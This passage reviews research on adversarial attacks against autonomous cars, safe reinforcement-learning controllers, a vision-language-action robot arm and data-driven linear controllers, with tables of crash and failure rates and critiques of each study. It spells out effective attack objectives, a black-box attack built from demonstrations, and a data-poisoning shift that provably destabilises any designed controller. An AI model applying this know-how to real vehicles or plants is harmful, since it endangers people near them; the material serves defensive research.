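A possible reason is that some cars have a memory like the tracker's that lasts longer. The researchers showed a car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four models still had the sign stored, and cleared it only after passing its location. An attacker who wants to hide a sign from such a car must succeed throughout the approach, because detecting the sign once is enough for the car to store it. For the same reason, an attacker who wants to create a false sign has to succeed only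 once. When Wang, Xie and colleagues recalculated published results to account for this memory, the success rates of some hiding attacks fell from roughly 50% to 90% to 6.6% or less, even for an attacker with full knowledge of the detector.

However, this memory doesn't explain the pattern among the four cars. The only car without it resisted all six attacks aimed at it, and the car that failed twice had it. A simpler explanation is that most of the stickers didn't transfer to the manufacturers' detectors.

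The tests took place at 5 mph on the roof of a car park. The researchers judged success by the sign display on the dashboard, and no car had to brake. A car takes about 22 seconds to cover the last 50 metres before a sign at 5 mph but less than 4 seconds at 30 mph, so the camera gets far fewer chances to see the sign at road speed. An attack that failed in the car park might therefore work on a road, and three attempts per combination would easily miss an intermittent effect.

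### Large detection errors with small effects, and the reverse

An earlier study, *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Driving Safety in Vision-Based Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhang, Lou and colleagues, 2021), compared an untargeted attack with a targeted one on the same two detectors, DSGN and Stereo R-CNN, which locate objects in three dimensions from a pair of cameras. For each of 600 recorded street scenes, a motion planner had to use the detected objects to find a path to a point 15 metres ahead in the same lane or an adjacent one. The researchers then checked whether the path would hit anything. The "safe driving rate" is the share of scenes in which the planner found a collision-free path.

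The untargeted attack added a faint perturbation to the whole image. Even the weakest version cut DSGN's average precision, a detection score lowered by both missed and invented objects, from 70.9% to 22.0% on easily visible objects. But the safe driving rate for staying in lane remained at about 96%. The perturbation mostly made the detector report nonexistent objects at the roadside, where they lower average precision but don't block the car's path.

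The targeted attack used a small patch that made the detector report a nonexistent object at the patch's position. When the patch was placed along the car's planned path, Stereo R-CNN's precision on easily visible objects fell only from 56.5% to 47.8%, but the safe driving rate for staying in lane fell from 95.3% to 54.7%. When the patch was away from that path, the safe driving rate was about the same as without an attack.

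Most of that drop came from scenes in which the planner found no path. Collisions also rose, from 1.1% to 4.7% of the planned paths. Zhang and colleagues count a failure to find a path as a safety risk, but a real car might well stop safely in that case.

They conclude that detection precision and driving safety are "decoupled", which is a little too strong. The most intense untargeted perturbation raised Stereo R-CNN's collision rate for moves into the right lane from 3.3% to 11.3%, so untargeted errors do some harm if there are enough of them. By contrast, patches made specifically for DSGN barely affected it. The experiment was also open-loop, because the planner worked from a single moment in each scene.

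### When the harm is delay

*SlowTrack* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2023) is a latency attack that overloads the tracker, the same component that saved the cars at the stop sign. Its perturbations fill the image with false detections. Detectors usually limit the number of objects they report per frame, so attacking the detector alone causes only moderate delay. The tracker, however, keeps lost objects on its list for some time in case they reappear. New false objects arrive in each frame before the old ones expire, so the list grows and the tracker has to compare every new detection with more objects.

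On a common tracker and a graphics card that some driving systems use, the attack slowed perception to about 1.1 seconds per frame. A car at 30 mph travels nearly 15 metres in that time, which is about its braking distance. Ma and colleagues added the delays to Apollo and simulated a vehicle changing lane and an intersection with a stop sign. Across four trackers, the car crashed in 95% of runs on average, compared with about 30% for two earlier attacks on the detector alone and none without an attack. The paper's introduction gives 70%, but its results table supports the higher figure. The crash rate grew with the delay. On the common tracker, the three attacks caused delays of roughly 0.2, 0.4 and 1.1 seconds, and the car crashed in 15%, 35% and 95% of 20 runs, respectively.

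These results required full knowledge of the detector. The researchers measured the delay on stored video and then injected it into the simulator, so the perturbed images never passed through a driving car's cameras. They left open whether the attack would work in the physical world. *SlowPerception* (2024) used a projector to cast perturbations into real driving scenes, filmed them from a car's viewpoint and measured an average delay of 2.5 seconds. This suggests the delay is feasible in the physical world, but the experiment didn't test whether a real car would crash.

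### Networks that steer directly from the images

The most recent results come from *AD²* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026), which tested two end-to-end driving agents, Transfuser and Interfuser, in the CARLA driving simulator on a single 1,130-metre route with dense traffic. All three attacks are untargeted, and the attacker can't query the agent or see inside it. The first blurs the camera images, an effect that sound waves can cause by disturbing an image stabiliser. The second adds faint patterns that detectors tend to mistake for objects, and the third simulates electromagnetic interference that leaves coloured stripes on the images. The lidar and other sensors keep working normally.

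The simulation runs at 20 frames per second, so an attack on every 11th frame occurs about twice a second. The table shows collisions, red lights run and the share of the route completed. The ghost-object results are for the smaller of two budgets, and the stripe results are for the most severe of three levels.

| Attack on the camera images | Transfuser | Interfuser |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 collisions, 0 red lights, 100% | 0 collisions, 0 red lights, 74% |
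| Blur, every frame | 11, 3, 65% | 2, 1, 9% |
| Blur, every 4th frame | 3, 0, 100% | 1, 1, 75% |
| Blur, every 11th frame | 2, 0, 100% | 0, 1, 100% |
| Ghost objects, every frame | 3, 0, 100% | 0, 1, 100% |
| Ghost objects, every 4th frame | 7, 0, 38% | 0, 1, 100% |
| Ghost objects, every 11th frame | 1, 0, 100% | 1, 1, 100% |
| Stripes, every frame | 0, 0, 0.3% | 1, 0, 100% |
| Stripes, every 4th frame | 0, 0, 100% | 3, 1, 100% |
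| Stripes, every 11th frame | 3, 0, 100% | 0, 0, 100% |

In the study's 18 attack settings, Transfuser hit something in 14 and Interfuser in 10. Some collisions were serious. When the attack used the larger ghost-object budget in every frame, Interfuser's one collision was with a pedestrian, as the size of the score deduction shows. Transfuser hit nothing under the heaviest stripes, but this means little because it got stuck after about three metres.

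Individual results are less reliable than the overall pattern. Transfuser drove perfectly with stripes in every fourth frame, but had three collisions with the same stripes in every 11th frame. With clean images, Interfuser drove so cautiously that it ran out of time, and it did better under three of the stripe settings. Sahu and colleagues suggest that the effect depends on whether a stripe happens to cover something important. Chance differences between runs are at least as likely to explain these results, since the study seems to report one run per setting and traffic in the simulator reacts to every small change in the car's behaviour. One clean run per agent also isn't enough to estimate how often it crashes without an attack.

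Blur has the most regular effect, with collisions increasing as blurred frames become more frequent. It is also the least specific to machine learning, since it removes detail that any model would need. The study does not compare the optimised ghost-object patterns with random noise of the same strength, so it can't show how much the optimisation added.

These agents can also fail with perfect images. In *Driving in Corner Case* (2025), two other end-to-end models, UniAD and VAD, collided in closed-loop tests when the surrounding cars drove in deliberately awkward ways. Models that collide in such traffic have little margin left for perception errors.

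End-to-end agents may well be more exposed to brief errors than systems with a separate tracker. Transfuser had collisions when the attack altered only one frame in 11, whereas Autoware removes a stop sign from its list only after five misses in a row. But this comparison is indirect, because the stop-sign patches hid one object while the attacks on Transfuser altered the whole image, and the roads and tasks were different. An end-to-end network can also learn a memory of its own. Interfuser applies a safety controller with explicit constraints to the network's output, and Sahu and colleagues credit this controller for Interfuser's smaller losses. End-to-end agents may be less exposed to latency attacks, because a network that does the same amount of computation for every image has no list of objects to overload. None of these studies ran the same attack on the same route against both designs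 many times, which a fair test would require.

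## What do untargeted attacks do to learned controllers and robots?

Reinforcement learning trains a controller, called a policy, by trial and error: the policy receives an observation, takes an action and earns a numerical reward, and training adjusts it so that the total reward rises. Safe reinforcement learning adds a second number, the cost, which counts breaches of a safety limit, and searches for the policy that earns the most reward while its average total cost stays within a threshold. Write V_r(π) for the total reward of a policy π, V_c(π) for its total cost and κ for the threshold. The problem is then

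maximise V_r(π), subject to V_c(π) ≤ κ.

An arbitrary error can affect reward and safety violations differently. A warehouse robot that stops halfway down an aisle earns little reward but breaches no safety limit, while one that exceeds its speed limit may earn more reward than usual. In most of the experiments below, attacks that only made a policy act differently, or do its task badly, harmed safety less than attacks that used some knowledge of what was dangerous.

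### Four aims

All the attacks on reinforcement learning in this section are evasion attacks that change the policy's observation, a list of numbers such as positions and speeds. The attacker replaces the true observation s with a false one, s̃, in which each number differs from its true value by at most ε. The policy chooses its action based on s̃, but the robot's next state depends on that action and the robot's true current state.

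| Aim | Objective | What a direct attack requires |
|---|---|---|
| Change the action as much as possible | maximise the difference between π(s̃) and π(s) | The policy |
| Minimise reward | minimise Q_r(s, π(s̃)) | The policy and an estimate of future reward |
| Maximise safety cost | maximise Q_c(s, π(s̃)) | The policy and an estimate of future cost |
| Steer to a chosen state | bring the predicted future state close to the chosen one | The policy and a model of how the plant moves |

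Q_r(s, a) and Q_c(s, a) are the expected total reward and cost after taking action a in state s. Many training methods produce a critic, a network that estimates such totals. An attacker who obtains the critic can use it to find the most damaging action.

An attack that aims only to change the controller's action is plainly untargeted, since any different action will do. Attacks that minimise reward or maximise cost don't specify how the robot fails, so they are failure-generic, as defined in the first section. Attacks that steer the robot to a chosen state are targeted.

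### Attacks that wait for the right moment

An attacker doesn't have to perturb every observation. *Baiting AI* (Pasikhani, Gope and colleagues, 2026) describes several earlier attacks that act only at selected times. One of them, the strategically timed attack, acts only when the policy's preference for one action over the others exceeds a threshold. Changing the action probably matters little when the policy rates all its actions about equally, but it could be serious when the policy strongly favours braking.

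The critical-point attack uses a model of the task to predict future states and estimate how much damage each possible attack would do. The antagonist attack instead uses the victim's reward function to train a second policy, which guides the attacker towards effective attacks with few steps. The "enchanting" attack, which is the steering attack from the table, predicts where a sequence of actions would lead and pushes the victim through a sequence that ends in a harmful state.

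### Why a good policy operates close to its limit

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*, study problems they call tempting, in which some policies that breach the safety limit earn more reward than any policy that stays within it. They prove that in these problems the best permitted policy reaches the limit exactly.

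An example shows why an optimal policy uses its whole cost allowance. Suppose the cost threshold is 5. A cautious policy has an average cost of 2 and a reward of 100, and a tempting policy has a cost of 50 and a reward of 130. A robot that follows the tempting policy in one episode out of 16, chosen at random, and the cautious one otherwise has an average cost of exactly 5 and a reward of about 101.9. This mixture is permitted and has a higher reward than the cautious policy alone, so the cautious policy wasn't optimal. The same mixing improves any policy with allowance to spare. The limit applies only to the average, so a single episode may exceed it.

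The proof implies that an attacker can cause unsafe behaviour by choosing false observations that maximise the robot's reward, provided the perturbation budget is large enough to raise it. The best permitted policy already earns the most reward possible within the safety limit, so if false observations make a robot following that policy earn more, the robot must be breaching the limit. Ordinary training also maximises reward, and an operator who monitors only task performance would see a robot doing unusually well.

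The policies in the experiments had average costs between 0 and 4.6, below the threshold of 5. How close the system physically is to violating a constraint may matter more than how close its average cost is to the threshold. A car that always drives just below the speed limit has a cost of zero, but a small error is enough to push it over the limit.

Liu and colleagues also derive an upper bound on the harm from perturbing a single observation:

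increase in expected cost ≤ 2Lε · C · (p + γ/(1 − γ)).

Here L is how sharply the policy's choice of action changes with the observation, C is the largest cost of one step, p is the highest probability of entering an unsafe state in the next step, and γ is the discount factor, which gives later steps less weight. Liu and colleagues argue from the term p for keeping a safe distance from unsafe states. That advice is sensible, but the bound gives it little support, because with γ = 0.995, as in their experiments, γ/(1 − γ) is 199, while p can't exceed 1. The bound in effect allows for one wrong action to spoil the rest of the episode, so it is very loose for a plant that recovers quickly.

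### Measured costs in simulation

The experiments used a simulated car, a drone and a four-legged "ant". In the running task, the robot earns reward for speed along a corridor and incurs cost for leaving it or exceeding a speed limit. In the circling task, it earns reward for following a circle that extends beyond the permitted area. The attacker had access to the policy and its critics, and ε was 0.05 for the car and 0.025 for the other robots. Episodes lasted 100 to 300 steps, and the table shows the average cost per episode over five training runs with 50 episodes each.

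| Task | No attack | Random noise | Change the action | Change the action, risky moments only | Maximise cost | Maximise reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, running | 0.2 | 16.7 | 0.0 | 3.7 | 184.0 | 184.1 |
| Drone, running | 0.0 | 20.5 | 48.3 | 1.8 | 79.0 | 78.8 |
| Ant, running | 1.3 | 2.2 | 7.1 | 2.5 | 65.6 | 120.7 |
| Car, circling | 1.3 | 29.6 | 4.9 | 21.9 | 38.6 | 89.2 |
| Drone, circling | 4.6 | 14.3 | 42.0 | 29.0 | 24.1 | 20.0 |
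| Ant, circling | 4.5 | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.3 | 67.4 | 80.6 |

Attacks that aimed to maximise cost or reward did more harm than those that aimed to change the action in five of the six tasks. In the running car task, the former led to a cost of 184 in a 200-step episode, which probably means the car was speeding most of the time, while the latter did no measurable harm.

For the car, the action-changing attack did even less harm to safety than random noise, though it cut the circling car's reward from 447 to 181. Liu and colleagues suggest that a robot that does its task badly may also stay away from the dangerous area. Consistent with this, an attack that directly minimised reward cut it by about a tenth to more than half in the four tasks where they tried it, without increasing safety violations.

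The reward-maximising attack made the robot appear to work normally in four of the six tasks. The running car's reward rose from 561 to 625 as it broke the speed limit. But the circling car's reward fell by a third, and the circling drone's fell from 707 to 122, so an operator would have noticed something wrong. The circling drone was also the only case where the action-changing attack caused the highest cost, possibly because the stronger attacks ended its flights early and a crashed drone incurs no further cost.

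The timed attack perturbed only the states that the cost critic judged riskiest, about a tenth of the total. It caused more cost than the continuous version in three tasks and less in the other three, so the claim that timing makes the attack more effective holds only for some tasks. A similar effect from a tenth of the perturbations would still be useful to an attacker who wants to avoid detection.

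How much harm the attack does also depends on the algorithm used to train the victim. The cost-maximising attack raised the running car's cost to 27 when the policy was trained with FOCOPS, compared with 184 under the previous algorithm.

### Attackers who know the safety rule but not the controller

Few real attackers would have the policy and its critics. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Jiang, Liu and Kong, 2026) compares attackers with different knowledge. All of them know the formal statement of the controller's goal and safety rule, and can read and change every sensor value. The white-box attacker also has the policy and a model of the plant. The black-box attacker has neither, but can use the same environment to train a substitute for the victim's policy and a second policy that learns to break the safety rule. During the attack,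 the second policy outputs a harmful action, and the attacker searches for a false observation that makes the substitute take it, hoping the real controller will do the same.

The controllers had to steer a point to a goal among hazards, drive a car around a circular track, turn a motor to a set angle and ride a simulated bicycle. Without an attack, they broke the safety rule in less than 2% of runs. The table shows the percentage of 500 runs in which they broke it under the largest attack budget, ε = 0.15. The attacks in the last two rows were also black-box.

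| Attack | Point | Car | Motor | Bicycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break the safety rule, white-box | 74.6% | 90.4% | 46.0% | 46.2% |
| Break the safety rule, black-box | 38.6% | 19.2% | 22.4% | 28.8% |
| Minimise reward (better of two methods) | 7.6% | 16.8% | 21.2% | 23.0% |
| Change the action as much as possible | 11.4% | 10.4% | 16.4% | 20.0% |

Knowing the safety rule clearly helped the black-box attacker against the point. Its advantage over minimising reward was 2.4 percentage points for the car and 1.2 for the motor, which chance could explain. The study has no random-noise baseline, so it doesn't show how much of the black-box effect noise alone would have produced. In a further test with controllers trained by four standard safe-learning algorithms, a black-box version of Liu and colleagues' cost-maximising attack did better than the new black-box attack. On the car, with the same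 budget, it caused breaches in 47% to 54% of runs, compared with 18% to 22% for the new attack.

Jiang and colleagues explain why minimising reward is often a weak way to put a robot in danger. Their controllers learn from a reward equal to either progress towards the goal or distance from danger, whichever is smaller. Until the robot reaches the goal, progress is usually the smaller of the two, so an attacker who lowers the reward mostly delays the task.

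This reasoning fails when doing the task is the same as staying safe, as with the pole-balancing cart, where a fallen pole both fails the task and breaks the safety rule. With ε at 0.02 or less, no attack had any effect. At 0.03, a learned reward-minimising attack made the controller fail in every run, the attack on the safety rule in 46% of runs, and the action-changing attack in 34%. Such a sharp threshold would be plausible for an unstable plant.

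The attacks also had to be stealthy, meaning that the false observations had to show better progress towards the goal than the true ones. But under the white-box attack at the largest budget, the point robot reached its goal in about 20% of runs, down from more than 95%. An independent sensor or an operator watching the robot would detect these failures, so the attack is stealthy only to a monitor that relies on the falsified readings.

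### Attacks built from recordings of safe behaviour

Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) give the attacker even less to work with in *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*. The attacker doesn't have the controller or the safety rule, can't test inputs on the controller beforehand, and knows about the victim only from 20 recordings of it working safely. The attacker also needs an environment for practising the same task and must be able to read and alter the controller's observations during the attack.

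From the recordings and the practice environment, the attacker builds three models:

- a danger score, which learns to distinguish states in the safe recordings from states that the attacker's own learner reaches;
- a substitute policy, which is that same learner after training;
- a prediction model, which estimates the next observation from the current one and an action.

At each step, the attacker searches for the false observation that makes the substitute choose an action whose predicted result has the highest danger score. The attacker then sends that observation to the real controller.

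The researchers attacked five simulated controllers at three budgets each. The attack caused more cost than random noise in 12 of the 15 conditions, and in 7 of those 12 it also did better than Liu and colleagues' cost-maximising and reward-maximising attacks, which had access to the victim's critics. The costs per episode of up to 300 steps at ε = 0.10 for four of the controllers were as follows.

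| Task | No attack | Random noise | Attack from recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car, circling | 0.7 | 39.1 | 96.8 |
| Car, running | 0.1 | 34.0 | 58.5 |
| Drone, circling | 0.0 | 11.7 | 43.2 |
| Drone, running | 0.0 | 128.8 | 65.6 |

The first two columns come from 20 episodes and the last from 50, so small differences mean little, but noise did about twice as much harm to the running drone as the optimised attack did. At this budget, all four controllers were fragile to disturbance in general, and an attacker could have caused many breaches without any model or recordings. At ε = 0.20, however, the optimised attack did more harm to the running drone than noise did, raising its cost to 256.

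The fifth controller drove a simulated car in MetaDrive with a speed limit of 10 km/h. At the largest budget, its reward fell only from 256.5 to 246.7, while steps above the limit rose from almost none to about 12 per episode. This supports the finding that a controller can become less safe with little loss of reward, although 12 steps isn't much in an episode of up to 1,001.

Recordings of a different safe policy for the same task worked about as well as recordings of the victim. A company that releases demonstrations of one robot may therefore expose other robots that do the same job. The researchers did not test recordings from a different task or a robot with different dynamics.

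Running cars trained with FOCOPS drove more slowly, earning a reward of 721 to 794 instead of 853, and had no breaches at budgets up to 0.10, which fits the idea that physical distance from the limit matters. Fan and colleagues also attacked policies that Liu and colleagues had hardened by training them on attacked observations. In the original tests, this training had cut the cost under the cost-maximising and reward-maximising attacks to 13.5 or less. Under the new attack, the hardened circling cars had a cost of about 66 and the hardened running drones 108 to 210. This was a harsh comparison because the new budget was two to four times the one used in the hardening, but it suggests that resistance to one attack does not guarantee resistance to a stronger or different one.

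### A small robot on an indoor track

Fan and colleagues also attacked a real wheeled robot as it drove around an indoor track. Its policy received a compressed version of the camera image, along with the measured speed and rate of turn. The attacker altered these 130 numbers directly, as an intruder in the robot's perception software might. The researchers didn't try to deceive the camera.

| Attack at ε = 0.1 | Runs in which the robot left the track |
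|---|---|
| None | 0 of 20 |
| Random noise | 0 of 5 |
| Change the action, no access to the controller (two versions) | 10 of 25 |
| Attack from recordings, no access to the controller | 17 of 19 |
| Maximise cost, using the victim's critic | 3 of 10 |
| Change the action, using the victim's policy | 5 of 5 |
| Danger score from recordings, using the victim's policy | 5 of 5 |

Knowledge of danger made a large difference when the attacker had no access to the controller, but none when the attacker had access to the policy, because changing the action as much as possible also drove the robot off the track every time. This robot had to steer constantly to stay on a narrow track, so almost any large steering error was dangerous, whereas a robot that performed badly in Liu and colleagues' tasks could stay in a safe area. The cost critic was a poor guide here because its estimate hardly changed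 within the attacker's budget, and following it mainly reduced the throttle.

Random noise had no visible effect on this robot, even at twice the budget (0 of 9 runs), so the danger came from optimising the perturbation. Random changes to 130 numbers may largely cancel out, while an optimised perturbation coordinates them.

The researchers did only a few runs, though a difference as large as 17 of 19 against 0 of 5 is very unlikely to be due to chance. They ran each condition in blocks instead of alternating between conditions, so a change in the battery or the light could have affected some comparisons. They also tested only one robot, with a speed limit of 0.36 metres per second.

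### Why a wrong token may hardly move a robot arm

A vision-language-action (VLA) model turns camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the can in the basket", into robot movements. Many VLA models build on language models, which produce text in units called tokens, and they represent movements as tokens too. Wang, Han and colleagues (2024) attacked OpenVLA, an open VLA model, in *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*. At each step, OpenVLA outputs seven values for a robot arm: three for changes in position, three for changes in rotation, and one for whether the gripper is open or closed.

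The model divides the range of each movement value into 256 equal bins and chooses one, as a classifier chooses a label. If the correct bin is 128 and an attack changes the output to 129, the attack has succeeded by the usual untargeted criterion, but the value has changed by only about 0.007, or 0.4% of its range. Changing the output to bin 0 would change the value by about 0.9. An image classifier's labels have no numerical order, but for a robot arm, as for a steering angle, the size of the error matters.

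Wang, Han and colleagues therefore wrote objectives that take the geometry of movement into account. In each formula below, x is the camera image, δ is a printed-looking patch added to it, F is the model, and CE is cross-entropy, a loss that grows as the model gives less probability to the stated bin. The baseline, plain misclassification, is the ordinary untargeted objective from the first section, with y as the correct bin:

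maximise CE(F(x + δ), y).

The action-discrepancy attack is untargeted and pushes each value towards whichever end of its range is farther from the correct value:

minimise Σ (ŷᵢ − yᵢ^far)².

Here ŷᵢ is the average of all the bins, weighted by the model's probabilities, and yᵢ^far is the farther end. The position-aware attack is also untargeted. It tries to turn the arm's movement away from the correct direction and to increase the distance between the two:

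minimise α·cos θ + β/‖ŷ − y‖.

In this formula, θ is the angle between the attacked and the correct movement, and α and β set the weight of each part. The targeted attack makes a chosen value t more probable:

minimise CE(F(x + δ), t).

In the tests, t was zero, which should hold the arm still in the chosen dimension.

### Failure rates of the attacked arm

The researchers tested the patches on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark with four groups of ten tasks, and ran each task 50 times. A run counted as a failure if the robot didn't finish within a time limit. They made some patches on a version of OpenVLA trained on one of these task groups, and others on the original model, using images from real robots. They had full access to the model they made each patch on, but most of the models they attacked were versions trained on other tasks. The results below are for attacks on the three position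 values, and the last two columns show the two task groups with complete results for every attack.

| Patch | Made on a simulation-trained model: average of four groups | Made on the original model: "Object" tasks | Made on the original model: "Goal" tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 11.6% | 20.8% |
| Random noise | 28.3% | 14.8% | 21.0% |
| Plain misclassification | 99.5% | 56.4% | 80.0% |
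| Action discrepancy | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Position-aware | 89.7% | 57.0% | 57.2% |
| Targeted, zero movement | 100% | 83.6% | 74.4% |

When the patch came from a closely related model, an attack that aimed only for misclassification made the robot fail almost every time. The patch pushed the output well beyond the neighbouring bin, although a shift of one bin would have counted as misclassification. The average deviation was 11.4% of the largest possible one, compared with 17.9% for the action-discrepancy attack, and both were large enough to make nearly every task fail.

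The choice of objective mattered when the patch had to work on a less similar model. The action-discrepancy patch still caused failure in every run, while the plain misclassification patch caused it in 56% and 80% of runs. The position-aware attack did no better than the baseline on one group and considerably worse on the other, so adding geometry to the objective isn't enough by itself.

Random patches raised the average failure rate by only about five percentage points, so nearly all the damage came from optimising the patches. By contrast, noise alone could push the simulated safe-learning controllers past their limits. One likely reason for the difference is that the noise affected every number in the observation, while a patch covers a small part of the image.

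The failure rate is a poor measure of physical danger because it counts every task unfinished at the time limit as the same failure. The targeted attack aimed to stop the arm from changing its position, which makes every task fail, and it achieved a 100% failure rate. The action-discrepancy patch also achieved 100%, but it caused large, erratic movements that could make the arm hit a person or an object.

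When the targeted attack held only one of the three rotation values at zero, the failure rate with a patch made in simulation was 67.6%, the lowest for any dimension. Wang, Han and colleagues explain that many tasks don't need this rotation. The design of a task can therefore reduce the effect of an error, just as feedback can.

Some of the optimised patches look like robot arm joints. The researchers suspect that OpenVLA was trained on too few kinds of robot and camera position, so a picture of a joint in the wrong place disturbs its estimate of where the arm is. If so, the patches exploit a weakness that comes from this training set and may work less well on models trained on more varied data. The argument about bins likewise applies only to models that encode movement in bins.

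The researchers also tried an action-discrepancy patch on a real industrial arm, a UR10e with a gripper and one fixed webcam. They report that the attack succeeded in more than 43% of 100 trials of grasping, placing and manipulating objects, where success apparently means that the robot failed its task. They don't report how often the same arm failed without a patch or with a random one. In simulation, the unattacked model failed in 23.5% of runs, so ordinary failures could account for much of the 43%. The arm moved erratically during the successful attacks, which the researchers considered a risk to people nearby, but they did not measure collisions or contact forces.

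## Can poisoned data make a controller unstable?

Poisoned data can make a controller unstable, at least in theory and in simulation. Unlike the attacks in the previous section, which falsified sensor readings, poisoning changes the controller itself, so the machine can fail even when every sensor works correctly. The clearest results concern linear controllers that engineers compute from recorded experiments. Researchers can calculate exactly how false data affect these controllers, but they usually have to measure the effect of poisoning on a neural network.

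### Computing a controller from recordings

Engineers traditionally write a physical model of a plant, such as equations for heat and flow in a chemical reactor, and design the controller from the model. In data-driven control, the engineer instead applies a series of inputs to the plant, records how it responds, and computes the controller directly from the recording. This is attractive for plants with many interacting inputs and outputs, which can be difficult or expensive to model.

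The state x(t) of such a plant is a list of numbers, for example temperatures and concentrations, and a linear plant obeys

x(t+1) = A·x(t) + B·u(t).

The matrices A and B replace the single numbers a and b from the pole example in the second section. The controller applies u(t) = K·x(t), where K is the feedback gain. The designer doesn't know A or B, but has a recording of the state before each step, the input, and the state after it. If the inputs vary enough (a property called persistent excitation), only one pair of A and B fits a noise-free recording, so the recording can replace the model.

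With the controller running, the state follows x(t+1) = (A + BK)·x(t). An eigenvalue of A + BK is a number λ for which (A + BK)v = λv for some nonzero v, so each step multiplies a deviation in the direction v by λ. The loop is stable if every eigenvalue has an absolute value below 1, as in the pole example, where the only eigenvalue is a + bk.

### The first attacks

In *Poisoning Attacks against Data-Driven Control Methods*, Russo and Proutiere (2021) gave what they believe was the first analysis of poisoning in this setting. They mainly attacked virtual reference feedback tuning, in which the engineer specifies how the closed loop should respond and an optimiser fits the controller's parameters to the recording. The attacker could read and alter the recording and knew the design method, but not the plant. The attack was untargeted because it searched for the change that most increased the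 designer's loss.

Two experiments simulated a flexible mechanical transmission, with 512 recorded samples. In one the input was a short pulse, and in the other it was a new random number at every step, which excites the plant much more fully. The table gives the size of the changes as a percentage of the recorded signal, and the share of 512 simulations in which the resulting control loop was unstable.

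| Change to inputs | Change to outputs | Unstable, pulse input | Unstable, random input |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% to 5.7% | 0% | 0% to 0.2% |
| 10% | 1% | 0.8% | 0% |
| 10% | 5.7% | 0.8% | 75.2% |
| 20% | 1% | 47.1% | 0% |
| 20% | 3.7% | 19.8% | 54.7% |
| 20% | 5.7% | 1.6% | 88.9% |

Russo and Proutiere conclude that richer excitation, which helps the designer, may also make attacks more effective. The table supports this only for larger changes to the outputs. With a 1% change, the pulse experiment was more vulnerable. Russo and Proutiere also prove that, for a change of fixed size, richer excitation limits how far the attacker can move the controller's parameters. This is compatible with their conclusion because the attacker's budget was a percentage of the signal, and the random input was about seven times as large overall as the pulse, so the attacker could make larger changes in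 absolute terms. A small movement of the parameters may also be enough to destabilise a loop.

In the pulse experiment, a larger attack budget sometimes made instability less common. This is possible because the attack maximised the designer's loss, which in that experiment was only weakly related to stability. Random noise at 20% of the input signal increased the loss far less than the optimised changes did.

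A targeted version of the attack, meant to make the loop imitate a response the attacker had chosen, was less successful. Changing the inputs by 10% and the outputs by 5.7% hardly altered the loop's step response. With changes of the same size and random inputs, the untargeted attack destabilised three quarters of the loops. However, Russo and Proutiere tried only one target response, which may have been particularly difficult to reach.

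Since there was almost no instability when the inputs were intact, they recommend strict checks on the integrity of the input data. This advice doesn't cover every design method. They also attacked a method that computes K directly from the recorded states and inputs, and found it less robust in a simulated batch reactor. Preliminary results suggested that, with inputs of typical size 1, changing only the recorded outputs by about 0.001 could make that loop unstable.

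### A shift that defeats every stabilising controller

*Data Poisoning Attacks Can Systematically Destabilize Data-Driven Control Synthesis* (Digge, Vanelli and colleagues, 2026) proves a much stronger result. The attacker falsifies the data so that the plant appears to have the matrix A + δI instead of A, where I is the identity matrix and δ is a number the attacker chooses. If |δ| is at least 2, every gain K that stabilises the apparent plant makes the real one unstable. The attacker doesn't need to know the plant or the design method and, unlike Russo and Proutiere's attacker, doesn't have to solve the designer's problem first.

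Suppose a plant has one state, with a = 0.8, b = 1 and δ = 2. Two recorded steps are enough to determine a and b.

| State before | Input | True state after | Falsified state after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 2.8 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 1.64 | 3.24 |

Each falsified value is the true value plus twice the previous state. From the false data, the designer correctly finds b = 1 but concludes that a = 2.8, which would make deviations nearly triple at every step without control. The designer therefore picks a strong gain, k = −2.5, and expects an eigenvalue of 2.8 − 2.5 = 0.3, but the real loop's eigenvalue is 0.8 − 2.5 = −1.7. A deviation of 1 becomes −1.7, then 2.89, then −4.9, and exceeds 200 after ten steps. Without a controller, the deviation would have decayed toward zero, because the real a is 0.8.

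No other choice of k would have helped, because the ranges that stabilise the apparent plant and the real one don't overlap. The apparent plant is stable only for k between −3.8 and −1.8, and the real one only for k between −1.8 and 0.2.

The proof for any number of states is short. Let λ be an eigenvalue of the real loop, with (A + BK)v = λv. The designer sees the loop A + δI + BK, and

(A + δI + BK)v = (λ + δ)v,

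so λ + δ is an eigenvalue of the apparent loop. The designer has made sure that |λ + δ| < 1. By the triangle inequality,

|λ| ≥ |δ| − |λ + δ| > 2 − 1 = 1.

The same holds for every eigenvalue, so the real loop is unstable in every direction.

Digge and colleagues also show that 2 is the exact threshold for this kind of shift. Below it, at least one gain stabilises both the apparent and the real plant, but the designer has no reason to pick that gain. A designer who wants the fastest possible response would aim for an apparent eigenvalue of 0. This puts the real eigenvalue at −δ, so a shift of 1 is then enough to prevent the real loop from settling.

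In a simulation of the batch reactor with 15 recorded samples and a shift of δ = −2, the design software reported success, but the reactor's state diverged. With moderate measurement noise, the same shift still moved every eigenvalue outside the stable range. With stronger noise, a larger shift was needed.

### Why the attack is untargeted

The attacker adds the same multiple of the state whatever the plant is, and can't tell in advance which temperature or position will reach a dangerous value first, or how quickly. That depends on the plant and on the gain the designer chooses. The attack is therefore untargeted in the sense that any form of instability achieves its aim. However, Russo (2022), in *Analysis and Detectability of Offline Data Poisoning Attacks on Linear Dynamical Systems*, lists making the loop unstable among targeted aims and reserves "untargeted" for attacks that only degrade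 performance.

Because the attacker lacks this knowledge, the attack makes larger changes to the data. The falsified part of each step changes by twice the size of the state, whereas Russo and Proutiere's attacks changed the outputs by at most 5.7%. Digge and colleagues suggest that an attacker who could estimate which directions of the loop are closest to instability might succeed with a much smaller change, but they leave this to future work.

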